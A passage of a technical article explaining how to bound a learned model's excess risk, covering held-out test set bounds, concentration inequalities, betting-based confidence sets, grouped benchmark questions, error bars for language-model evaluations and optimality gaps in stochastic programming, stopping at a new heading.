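# Estimating a learned model's excess risk from data, with and without a separate test set

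## Risk, excess risk and confidence

In statistical learning theory, the excess risk of a model is its expected loss on new data minus the expected loss of a reference model. The reference is either the best model the learning algorithm could have returned or the best possible predictor. Nobody can compute excess risk exactly, because both expected losses depend on the probability distribution behind the data, and the learner has only a finite sample from that distribution. But the learner can use the sample to bound excess risk at a stated level of confidence. The theory of such bounds originated in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s together with the support vector machine, a classification method, according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008).

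As a running example, suppose a team has 10,000 emails labelled by people as spam or not spam. It trains a classifier on 8,000 of them and keeps the other 2,000 out of every step that produces the classifier. The finished classifier makes 100 mistakes on these held-out emails, an error rate of 5%. Many reports of machine learning results give only a figure like this. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that they should instead give a bound computed from the test set. The 5% does not show how far the classifier's true error rate may be from it, or how much of that true error a better classifier could have avoided.

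### Loss, risk and the data

An example is an input paired with a label. The standard assumption is that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same fixed distribution and no draw influences another. This distribution can have any shape, but the new data must come from it too. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as a case where the assumption fails badly, since chemists hand-pick the compounds they test. In the running example, it would fail if the 2,000 held-out emails came from a later month with new kinds of spam.

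A loss function measures how bad a prediction is. Classification usually uses the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct label. Numerical prediction usually uses the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The risk of a model f, written R(f), is its expected loss on a new example. With 0-1 loss, this is the long-run error rate. The model's empirical risk Rₙ(f) is its average loss on a sample of n examples, and is usually called training error when that sample is the training data.

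Risk here means the risk of one particular trained model. In *Wild refitting for black box prediction*, Wainwright (2025) calls this "instance-wise risk" to distinguish it from the average risk over all the training sets the learner might have received. Some popular methods, including cross-validation, estimate the average instead.

Even a perfect learner usually has some risk left, because the input does not fully determine the label. People who sort spam by hand mislabel some of it. Classes also overlap. For example, if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, any rule that guesses sex from height alone is wrong for at least 40% of people of that height. The best possible rule, called the Bayes classifier, picks the more probable label for every input. Its risk, R\*, is called the Bayes risk.

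### Two parts of excess risk, and two bounds

A learning algorithm chooses from a hypothesis class, the set of all models it can return. Let h be the model it did return and g the model in the class with the lowest risk. The excess risk of h over the Bayes classifier then splits exactly:

R(h) − R\* = [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R\*]

The first bracket is the estimation error, or the excess risk over the best model in the class. It arises because the learner had to find g from a finite sample. The second bracket is the approximation error, which depends on the choice of class but not on the sample. Enlarging the class can only lower the approximation error, but it typically raises the estimation error.

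Von Luxburg and Schölkopf note that statisticians also call these two parts variance and bias. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that the two pairs are similar but not the same. Variance compares a fitted model with the average of the models that different training sets would produce, and that average need not be the best model in the class. For neural networks, training may also stop before it reaches the lowest training error in the class. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this shortfall separately as optimization error, while the exact split above includes it in the first bracket.

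Subtracting a lower bound on the reference risk from an upper bound on R(h) gives an upper bound on excess risk. The lower bound is much harder to get. The team can count the classifier's mistakes on held-out emails, but it has neither g nor the Bayes classifier, so a useful lower bound on the risk of either takes other methods or further assumptions. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so an upper bound on risk is also an upper bound on excess risk, though perhaps a very loose one. A classifier with a 5% risk has almost no excess risk if noise makes 5% of the labels unpredictably wrong, but all 5% is excess if the labels are clean and the input determines them. The team cannot tell from the 100 mistakes alone which case it is in. A lower bound on the Bayes risk is also a lower bound on the risk of g, the best model in the class, since g cannot beat the Bayes classifier.

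### Excess risk and the generalization gap

Much of the theory of generalization deals with the generalization gap, which is a model's risk minus its training error. This gap is easy to confuse with excess risk, and *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the two differ. The learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance σ² by the average of n draws, under squared loss. The best constant prediction, the true mean, has risk σ². The sample average has an expected risk of σ² + σ²/n, so its expected excess risk is σ²/n. Its expected training error is σ² − σ²/n, because the average fits its own sample more closely than the true mean does. The expected gap is therefore 2σ²/n, twice the expected excess risk.

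In classification the two can differ much more. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) built an artificial task for which excess risk can be computed exactly. One feature carries all the information about a binary label, 16 others are irrelevant, and random flips of the label give a Bayes risk of 0.15. Nikolaou trained five learners on 4,096 examples, and all five fitted the noisy labels almost perfectly. The table adds a model that ignores its input and always predicts the same label. Its figures follow from the definition of the task, in which both labels are equally common. Risk and gap for the other rows follow from Nikolaou's training errors and excess risks.

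| Model | Training error | Risk | Generalization gap | Excess risk over Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | about 0.500 | 0.500 | about 0 | 0.350 |
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.001 | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.001 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.001 | 0.214 | 0.213 | 0.064 |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 0.001 | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.001 | 0.281 | 0.280 | 0.131 |

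The constant model has almost no generalization gap but the highest excess risk of the models compared. Memorize-and-smooth, a learner that Nikolaou designed for this purpose, has a large gap and almost no excess risk. It returns the stored label for any input it saw in training, even if that label is wrong. For a new input, it takes a majority vote among training examples that share the informative feature, so the wrong labels rarely affect its prediction. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training example, so label errors carry over to its predictions on new inputs.

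When training error is zero, the gap equals the risk, as *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) notes in discussing bounds for such learners. No valid bound on the gap can therefore be lower than the Bayes risk, however good the model is. The gap ranks the five memorizers correctly, but it less than doubles from best to worst, while excess risk grows by a factor of 131.

Standard methods show the same thing, which matters because an artificial task with a purpose-built learner is weak evidence about practice. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) describes experiments with kernel machines, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The experimenters replaced a share q of the labels with random ones and made the machines fit every label exactly. With two classes, half of the random labels are wrong on average, so no classifier can have a risk below q/2. Machines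 with one common type of kernel had a risk very close to the Bayes risk even at q = 0.8, where the gap between their training error of zero and their risk must be at least 0.4.

A classifier that memorizes its training data can still have high risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe an example with points spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the true label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 at or above 0.5. The classifier returns the stored label for each training point and predicts +1 everywhere else. Its training error is 0, but its risk is 1/2, compared with a Bayes risk of 0.

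### Why training error is too low

That classifier is an extreme case of a general bias. Suppose the learner returns the model h with the lowest training error in its class (an empirical risk minimizer), and let g be the model in the class with the lowest true risk. On every sample, the training error of h is at most that of g. Since g does not depend on the sample, its training error equals its risk on average. Hence the average of Rₙ(h) is at most R(g), which is at most R(h). The training error of h is therefore too low on average, even as an estimate of the lowest risk in the class.

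Coin tosses show how large the bias can get. A Georgia Tech lecture, *A first model of learning*, gives the example of tossing fair coins ten times each. A single coin has about a 0.1% chance of coming up heads every time, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 coins does so is about 62%. Justin Domke's course notes *Cross Validation* explain that the coin with the best record was probably lucky, and its future record will be worse.

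Now suppose each coin is a classifier that labels every email by a toss, so its risk is exactly 50%. The table gives the average training error of the classifier that does best on the training sample.

| Training examples | One classifier, chosen in advance | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 48.2% | 47.3% |

The bias shrinks with more data and grows with more candidates. Even the best of a million useless classifiers looks only slightly better than chance on 8,000 examples. But real hypothesis classes can be much richer, and a class that can produce every possible labelling of the 8,000 emails always contains a model with no training mistakes.

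Trusting the winner's score is a mistake because the model was chosen after the data were seen. For a model fixed beforehand, with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that its average loss on n examples differs from its risk by ε or more. The bound is 2exp(−2nε²). *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains why this does not carry over to a trained model. Each fixed model has a small set of bad datasets, on which its average loss is misleading. These sets differ from model to model, so the inequality does not rule out that every dataset is bad for the model the learner picks from it. This happens with the classifier that stores the training labels and otherwise predicts +1, whose training error differs from its risk by 50 percentage points on every draw.

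The simplest repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For 1,000 coins and ten heads, the sum is 1,000/1,024, or 98%, where the exact answer is 62%. The union bound overcounts, but it holds however the events depend on one another. Applied to a list of m models fixed in advance, it limits the probability that any of them strays by ε or more to 2m·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving gives

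ε = √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 8,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.5 percentage points for one model, 2.6 for 1,000 models and 3.3 for a million. The best of 1,000 coins had a training error that was on average 1.8 points below its risk, which is more than the margin for one model but less than the margin for 1,000.

A margin ε that holds for every model on the list also bounds the excess risk of the chosen model h over the best model on the list, g. The risk of h is at most its training error plus ε, its training error is no higher than g's, and g's training error is at most g's risk plus ε. So R(h) is at most R(g) + 2ε, plus any optimization error. For 1,000 models, the 2ε term is 5.1 points, which is valid but of little use to a team whose classifier errs on about 5% of emails. The formula also fails for an infinite class, where m is infinite. Part of the problem is that the union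 bound counts near-duplicate models separately, even though their training errors would differ from their risks by more than ε on almost the same datasets.

### What a 95% bound guarantees

The probability δ refers to the draw of the data. If 1,000 teams each collect their own 10,000 emails, train a classifier and compute an upper bound on its risk by the same 95% method, the classifiers, their risks and the bounds will differ. On average, at least 950 of the bounds will be true.

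Once a classifier has been trained, its risk is a fixed number, and the bound on it is either true or false. The guarantee therefore does not mean that a particular classifier's risk has a 95% probability of being below its bound. Calculating such a probability would require a prior distribution over possible risks, and the result would depend on that prior.

A 95% bound can be valid over repeated draws of the data and yet be known to be false for the data in hand. Suppose a method outputs "risk at most 0%" when some irrelevant feature appears in the data, which happens in 5% of draws, and "risk at most 100%" otherwise. For any classifier that ever errs, this is a valid 95% bound, because it is true in the other 95% of draws. A team that has counted 100 mistakes and receives "at most 0%" still knows that its bound is false. Sensible methods do not behave like this, but their validity alone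 does not rule it out. A guarantee that holds given the particular data already seen is stronger and needs its own proof.

The guarantee also applies only to a bound chosen before anyone saw its value. If 20 teams with independent data each use a method that fails exactly 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of their bounds is false. The lowest of the 20, selected after the results are in, is no longer a 95% bound.

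A bound on excess risk can fail if either the upper bound on the classifier's risk or the lower bound on the reference risk is false. If each holds with 97.5% confidence, then by the union bound their difference is valid at 95%, even when both come from the same emails. Zero cannot be false as a lower bound, so a team that settles for it needs only 95% confidence in the upper bound.

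## Bounding the error of one fixed model with a held-out set

Bounding the classifier's risk from above is the easier half of bounding its excess risk, because with held-out examples it is the same problem as bounding a coin's probability of heads from a series of tosses. The team with 100 mistakes on 2,000 held-out emails can solve this problem exactly, without knowing how the classifier works or which hypothesis class it came from.

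### From a count of mistakes to a bound

We first hold fixed the 8,000 training emails and any random numbers used in training, which fixes the classifier h. The held-out emails had no part in producing h, so h misclassifies each one with probability R(h), independently of the others. The number of mistakes K in m held-out emails therefore has a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R(h).

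The second step is to find the exact upper bound, which is the largest risk p at which the chance of making no more than the observed 100 mistakes is at least δ. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 5.9%. If the risk were 6%, the classifier would make 120 mistakes on average, and the chance of 100 or fewer would be about 3%. If the risk were 5.8%, that chance would be about 7%.

This bound can be false only if K is so low that, under the true risk, a count of K or lower had a probability below δ. The total probability of all such counts is also below δ. This holds for every training set, so it also holds on average over training sets, and the bound is false in at most 5% of draws of the full 10,000 emails. Langford calls this bound the test set bound. Clopper and Pearson published the two-sided version in 1934.

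A computer inverts the binomial tail instantly, but simpler formulas show what the bound depends on. They start from Markov's inequality: the probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches c is at most its mean divided by c. Applying this to e^(−λK), for any λ > 0, gives

P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) · (p·e^(−λ) + 1 − p)^m

The best choice of λ turns the right side into exp(−m·kl(q, p)), where q = k/m is the observed error rate and

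kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The function kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, measures how badly p fits q. The Chernoff bound is the largest p for which kl(q, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m. Since kl(q, p) is never less than 2(p − q)², a looser bound follows, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's:

R(h) ≤ q + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

The table gives all three bounds for 2,000 held-out emails and δ = 0.05.

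| Bound | 100 mistakes | 10 mistakes | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 5.9% | 0.85% | 0.15% |
| Chernoff | 6.3% | 0.99% | 0.15% |
| Hoeffding | 7.7% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Hoeffding's margin is 2.7 points regardless of the number of errors, because it has to hold even when the loss has the largest possible variance. The variance of a single 0-1 loss is p(1 − p), where p is the classifier's risk. This peaks at 0.25 when the risk is 50% and is only 0.0475 when the risk is 5%. Hoeffding's bound is therefore loosest, relative to the other bounds, for good classifiers.

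### No mistakes, and rare failures

The probability that a classifier with risk p makes no mistakes on m emails is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives an upper bound on the risk, 1 − δ^(1/m), which is just under ln(1/δ)/m. At 95% confidence, this is about 3/m.

The same formula gives the sample size needed to certify that a failure is rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes 2,995 tests without a failure. For once in 10,000 it takes 29,956, and for once in a million about 3 million. With Hoeffding's bound, the once-in-10,000 claim would take 150 million tests. If the team wants to allow one failure, that claim takes about 47,400 tests, and the team has to decide this before it sees the results.

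A good model can easily fail such a test. A model that fails once in 20,000 cases has half the failure rate that the once-in-10,000 claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 cases without a failure. To pass the test 95% of the time, a model would have to fail only about once in 584,000 cases.

### The case against the normal approximation

The most familiar error bar is the normal interval, q ± 1.96·√(q(1 − q)/m). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent losses approximately follows a bell curve. For 100 mistakes in 2,000 examples, the normal interval runs from 4.0% to 6.0% and the exact two-sided interval from 4.1% to 6.0%, so the choice hardly matters. But if the classifier makes no mistakes, the normal interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the risk is known to be exactly zero.

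Langford recommends reporting the exact bound mainly because learned models are meant to have low error rates, where the binomial distribution looks least like a bell curve. The exact bound always lies between 0 and 1, and its true confidence is never below the stated level. It is also nearly as tight as a bound can be, since for most risks it fails in close to a fraction δ of draws.

The published comparisons exaggerate the difference between the exact and normal intervals. Shah and Shanian (2009), in *Hold-out Risk Bounds for Classifier Performance Evaluation*, compared the two for six learning algorithms on 16 public datasets. On 4,062 test mushrooms, a naive Bayes classifier had an error rate of 9.1%. The exact interval ran from 8.3% to 10.1%, while their normal interval ran from −49% to 67%. They appear to have used the spread of a single loss without dividing by √m, a step that Langford's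 printed recipe also omits. With the division, the normal interval runs from 8.2% to 10.0%. Dividing by √m doesn't fix the normal interval when a classifier makes no mistakes. On 107 test samples of glass, one classifier made none, so its normal interval had zero width, while the exact upper limit was about 3%.

Holding out the 2,000 emails also leaves fewer examples for training the classifier. Langford points out that for some learning problems, that many extra training examples would cut the risk from 50% to zero.

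### Losses between 0 and 1

Suppose the classifier outputs a probability that an email is spam, and the team scores it by the squared difference from the true label, which is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. The binomial calculation no longer applies because these losses can take any value between 0 and 1. The Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds still hold, with the average loss in place of q. For an average loss of 0.040 on 2,000 emails, the Chernoff bound is 0.052 and the Hoeffding bound is 0.067.

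Neither bound uses the spread of the losses. If their standard deviation is only 0.10, the average is more precise than these bounds allow for. Bernstein's inequality exploits a low variance but requires knowing it. Empirical Bernstein bounds use the sample variance V instead. In Maurer and Pontil's version,

R(h) ≤ average loss + √( 2V·ln(2/δ) / m ) + 7·ln(2/δ) / (3(m − 1))

The last term accounts for not knowing the variance, and it shrinks quickly as m grows. The bound in this example is 0.050, slightly better than Chernoff's. For 100 mistakes in 2,000, however, the bound is 6.8%, worse than Chernoff's 6.3%. With 0-1 loss, the mean already determines the variance, so estimating the variance separately doesn't help.

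Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get tighter intervals from a betting game. For each candidate risk p, a player starts with one unit of money and bets on each loss before seeing it. A loss X multiplies the money by 1 + λ(X − p). The player chooses the stake λ using only earlier losses, and keeps it small enough that the money can never become negative. If p is the true risk, X − p has mean zero, so the expected money stays at 1. By Markov's inequality, the money then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The confidence set consists of every p for which the money does not reach 1/δ.

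For the 2,000 emails with 0-1 loss, suppose a player guesses in advance that the error rate is 5%. Against p = 6.3%, the best stake for this guess multiplies the player's money by 1.01387 for each correct label and by 0.7937 for each mistake. Starting with 1 unit, the player has 21.5 units after 1,900 correct labels and 100 mistakes. This is more than 1/0.05 = 20, so the player rejects 6.3%. Against 6.2%, the player ends with 14 units, so 6.2% stays in the confidence set. This game gives the same cut-off as Chernoff's bound. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are also special cases of betting.

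The gain comes from stakes that adapt to the losses seen so far. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use such stakes to derive a closed-form empirical Bernstein interval. As the number of examples grows, its 95% margin approaches 2.72 standard errors, compared with 2.96 for Maurer and Pontil's interval and 1.96 for the normal approximation. Hoeffding's margin is also 2.72 standard errors, but with the standard deviation set to its largest possible value, 0.5. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's full betting intervals were even narrower in simulations because they also adapt to lopsided losses.

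The guarantee also holds throughout the game, since a player who plans to stop on first reaching 20 units still ends with 1 unit on average. The team could therefore label emails one at a time and stop once the bound is low enough. The exact binomial bound does not allow this, because it assumes a sample size that does not depend on the results.

### Losses without an upper limit

All these bounds assume that the loss has a known maximum. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true label, has no maximum. It is 6.9 when that probability is 0.001 and infinite when it is zero.

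Suppose one email in 10,000 is of a rare kind. A sample of 2,000 emails has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If the classifier's loss on each rare email is L, these emails add L/10,000 to its risk, and L can be arbitrarily large. When the sample contains no rare emails, the observed losses don't depend on L. No method can therefore use the observed losses to compute a finite 95% upper bound on risk that is valid for every model and distribution.

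The team can restore a limit on the loss by changing the classifier. If it forces all predicted probabilities to lie between 0.001 and 0.999, no loss exceeds 6.9, and the earlier bounds apply once the losses are divided by 6.9. Hoeffding's margin then becomes 0.19, which may be more than the average loss of a good classifier. Empirical Bernstein and betting bounds widen less if most losses are small. All of these bounds apply only to the modified classifier. The team could instead cap the recorded losses and leave the classifier unchanged. A lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true risk, but an upper bound on it may not be an upper bound on the true risk, because the capped average leaves out any loss above the cap. The team could also assume a limit on the variance, but it cannot confirm that limit from the sample.

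### Conditions for a valid bound

The held-out emails must have had no influence on the classifier. Langford describes the bound as a protocol in which the learner commits to a classifier before seeing the test examples. A team breaks the protocol if it uses held-out mistakes to decide when to stop training, where to set the spam threshold or which of several classifiers to keep. The number of mistakes then no longer follows a binomial distribution with the classifier's risk as its parameter, and reusing the same set requires separate corrections.

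The held-out emails and those the classifier will sort in use must also be i.i.d. Dependence between emails is easy to overlook when a dataset looks large.

### Test items that come in groups

Suppose the 2,000 held-out emails consist of 200 mailings of ten similar messages each. A classifier that misjudges one message tends to misjudge the others in the same mailing. If each group has g items and any two losses in the same group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is 1 + (g − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. This factor is called the design effect, and dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. If ρ = 1, the effective sample size of the 2,000 emails is 200.

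Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the usual standard error with one that includes correlations within groups of questions, using three language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each text passage, and MGSM contains 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column of the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the second standard error to the first.

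| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

If the emails were as strongly grouped as the MGSM questions, 2,000 of them would give about as much information as 570 independent emails, and the upper bound for a 5% error rate would rise from 5.9% to about 6.8%. The 6.8% figure is approximate because it depends on an estimated correlation. We can get a strict bound by treating each mailing's average loss as one observation between 0 and 1. With 200 independent mailings of equal size, Chernoff's bound is then 9.7%.

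In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) held the number of questions fixed and varied only how many templates they came from, using GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each maths problem from a template. The standard deviation of a small model's score rose from 2.7 points with 100 questions from 100 templates to 9.2 points with ten questions from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about as wide, and its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, fell from 99% to 51%. The estimated correlation within templates was 0.74, so the 100 questions from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent questions.

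Grouping mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks drawn at random. But grouping is also hard to correct for when the test set has few groups. When Qiu resampled whole groups from the test set, the intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates and never with a single repository, because a test set with one group contains no information about differences between groups. Widening the intervals using a correlation estimated from other data brought coverage to between 93% and 98%.

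### Error bars on language-model benchmarks

Miller recommended normal intervals for language-model scores, with the correction for groups where needed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that many newer benchmarks are too small for these intervals. Expert-written questions are expensive, and some benchmarks have only 15 or 20 questions. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, the normal intervals for some models had zero width, and those for others extended below 0% or above 100%.

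To measure coverage, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage also fell short of 95% for bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results.

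Coverage averages 92.5%, but it is lower for good models. For a model with a true error rate of 5% tested on 100 questions, the binomial distribution gives a coverage of 88%. Almost all the misses are optimistic. When the model makes two mistakes or fewer, which has a probability of 12%, the whole interval lies below the true error rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval keeps each candidate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from p itself, so it has a nonzero width even when the model makes no mistakes. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail scores, after simulations with fewer than 100 items in which bootstrap intervals were overconfident in almost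 all settings.

Both papers judge intervals largely by average coverage, and prefer Wilson's interval to the exact one partly because it is narrower. But the Wilson interval doesn't guarantee its stated coverage for every individual model. Suppose a model's true error rate is 0.17% and the test has 100 questions. Even one mistake puts the interval's lower end at 0.18% or higher, so the interval contains the true rate only when the model makes no mistakes, which happens 84% of the time. A team that has to certify its own model should therefore use the exact bound.

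Bowyer and colleagues found that when questions were grouped and data were scarce, normal intervals contained the true value less often than their stated level, even with Miller's correction. Only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups reached that level. Their main simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the data came from the model it assumed, but the method also did well when they changed the distribution of true accuracies.

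A language model can give different answers to the same question, which adds another source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. More runs per question reduce only the prediction noise, so it is a mistake to treat every run as an independent test. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a result from code evaluation in which intervals that pooled the runs this way were about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide for new problems.

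A calculation from Miller's variance formula shows how both can happen. Suppose a model's chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and it answers each one ten times. The pooled standard error is then 1.2 times the correct one for those particular questions, but only half the correct one for new questions. Risk is the expected loss on new examples, so the standard error for new questions is the relevant one. Averaging the runs for each question, then computing the standard error across those averages, gives the correct value.

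The grades can also be wrong. Many evaluations use a second language model as a judge, and a bound computed from its grades applies only to those grades, which may be biased. Arawjo tested comparisons between systems that performed equally well. On five-point ratings, high agreement between judge and humans did not protect against false findings of a difference under most measures of agreement. These findings were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random subset and the judge's average error on that subset is used to correct the overall score. If the squared correlation between judge and human grades is 0.4, using the judge makes each human grade as informative as about 1.5 human grades without it.

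## Estimating the best achievable risk

The held-out emails give an upper bound of 5.9% on the classifier's risk. To bound its excess risk, the team also needs a lower bound on the risk of the reference model. If the reference is the best model in the hypothesis class, the team can compute this lower bound from the training emails. If the reference is the Bayes classifier, the team needs strong assumptions or more than one label per email, because ordinary labelled data is not enough.

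### A lower bound from the training error

Let g again be the model in the class with the lowest risk. Since g does not depend on the sample, its training error is an average of n independent losses with mean R(g), and Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed model applies. With probability at least 1 − δ₂,

R(g) ≥ Rₙ(g) − √( ln(1/δ₂) / (2n) )

The team cannot compute Rₙ(g), because it does not know which model g is. But suppose it can find M, the lowest training error of any model in the class. Since g belongs to the class, Rₙ(g) is at least M, so the inequality still holds with M in its place. Let U be a held-out upper bound on R(h) that fails with probability at most δ₁. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂,

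R(h) − R(g) ≤ U − M + √( ln(1/δ₂) / (2n) )

Suppose M is 3% on the 8,000 training emails, or 240 mistakes, and the team splits δ = 0.05 equally between the two bounds. The exact held-out bound at 97.5% confidence is 6.05%. Hoeffding's deviation term is 1.52 points, so R(g) is at least 1.48% and the excess risk is at most 4.57 points. An exact binomial bound is tighter. For 240 mistakes in 8,000, it gives R(g) ≥ 2.64%, so the excess risk is at most 3.4 points. This bound is valid because g made at least 240 mistakes, and more mistakes would only raise the lower bound.

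The formula does not include the size of the class, whereas a margin that covers every model at once grows with the class. Size still matters indirectly, because M falls further below R(g) as the class grows, as it did with the coin-tossing classifiers.

The classifier h does not have to belong to the reference class. The team could compare a neural network with 1,000 simple filtering rules, and find M by running every rule on the training emails. A negative bound would show that the network beats all the rules. The team can also compute M on all 10,000 emails, as long as h is unchanged. The held-out emails are then used in both bounds, and the deviation term falls to 1.36 points.

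### When the minimum is unknown or zero

M has to be the global minimum, or a number known to be no higher. The training error of h does not qualify. If h makes 240 training mistakes and another model in the class makes 100, subtracting h's training error of 3% gives a bound that isn't guaranteed to hold. Many learning algorithms minimize a smoother loss, such as log loss, and the model with the lowest log loss may not make the fewest mistakes.

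*Toward Theoretical Guidance for Two Common Questions in Practical Cross-Validation* (Ram, Gray and colleagues, 2023) describes approximate training by a tolerance ρ, the most by which the training error may exceed the minimum. Some solvers guarantee a value of ρ. If the guarantee is for the same loss that the team uses to measure risk, the team can subtract ρ from its training error and use the result as M. A tolerance of half a point would raise the 4.57-point bound to 5.07. Useful guarantees of this kind are usually unavailable for neural networks.

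A class that can fit the training data perfectly causes a different problem. M is then zero and the formula gives a negative lower bound on R(g), so the team has to use zero instead. The upper bound on excess risk is then just the upper bound on risk, here 5.9% if the team uses all of δ for the held-out bound. This bound can be far too pessimistic. Nikolaou's memorize-and-smooth learner had an excess risk of 0.1 points, but this method could not have shown that it was below 15.1 points.

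### Optimality gaps in stochastic programming

Planners face the same problem when they must decide something, such as where to station trucks, before they know the demand. They typically draw random scenarios, find the decision with the lowest average cost over them, and then ask how much its expected cost exceeds the lowest possible. This difference, called the optimality gap, is the excess risk if we treat decisions as models, scenarios as examples and cost as loss.

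The sample optimum is the lowest average cost that any decision achieves on n sampled scenarios. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* that it is on average no higher than the true lowest expected cost, for the same reason that the minimum training error is too low. They also proved that this downward bias never grows as n increases.

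The second fact follows from writing the average over n + 1 scenarios as the average of n + 1 smaller averages, each leaving out one scenario. Choosing the best decision for each smaller average separately gives an average cost no higher than using one decision for all of them. So on average, the optimum for n + 1 scenarios is at least as high as the optimum for n. When n = 1, the planner knows exactly what will happen, and the bound is loosest. Neither proof requires the cost to be smooth or convex.

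If a problem is too hard to solve exactly, a relaxed version still gives a valid lower bound, though a looser one, because its optimum is never above the original optimum. Mak and colleagues discuss one such bound, by Higle and Sen, which allows a different decision for each scenario and adds a positive or negative term to the objective for each decision.

To get a confidence interval, Mak and colleagues solved 30 independent batches of scenarios and used the mean and spread of the 30 optima. In their first version, they estimated the candidate decision's cost on separate scenarios and subtracted the mean optimum. In the second, they computed the candidate's cost and the optimum on the same scenarios in each batch. A scenario that raises the cost of one good decision usually raises the cost of another, so the difference varies much less than either cost. The table gives their 95% upper bounds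 on the gap, in each problem's cost units. The last column shows roughly how many times more scenarios the first version would need to match the second version's margin of error.

| Problem | Separate scenarios | Same scenarios | Second bound as share of total cost | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle allocation | 328 | 28 | 0.2% | 4,100 |
| Power-system capacity | 1,329 | 243 | 0.08% | 460 |
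| Motor freight | 2,616 | 187 | 0.07% | 1,300 |
| Telecom network | 1.09 | 0.77 | 8% | 17 |

The two versions tested different candidate decisions, so their bounds are not strictly comparable, but the last column uses only the margins of error. The telecom problem gained least, even with 1,000 scenarios per batch instead of 25. The estimated gap makes up 0.69 of its 0.77, which may reflect a poor decision, a sample optimum that is still too low, or both.

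Planners can simulate new scenarios, but the team has only 8,000 training emails. Splitting them into thirty batches would leave about 267 emails in each, and the minimum error on 267 emails is much lower than on 8,000. For the 1,000 coin-tossing classifiers, whose true risk is 50%, the minimum would average about 40% instead of 48.2%.

*Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging* (2018) replaces separate batches with many resampled subsets of the same data and averages their optima. This gives a better trade-off between tightness and statistical accuracy, especially for small samples, but requires solving many more problems. In *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (2005), Bayraksan and Morton instead looked for a procedure that takes less computation than solving the usual 30 or so problems. Mak and colleagues note that solving one can be enough when the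 best decision is unique, because the sample optimum is then approximately normally distributed around the true one. The formula with M also needs only one minimization. It holds at every sample size and does not require a unique best model, but the loss must have a known maximum.

### Comparison with a named rival

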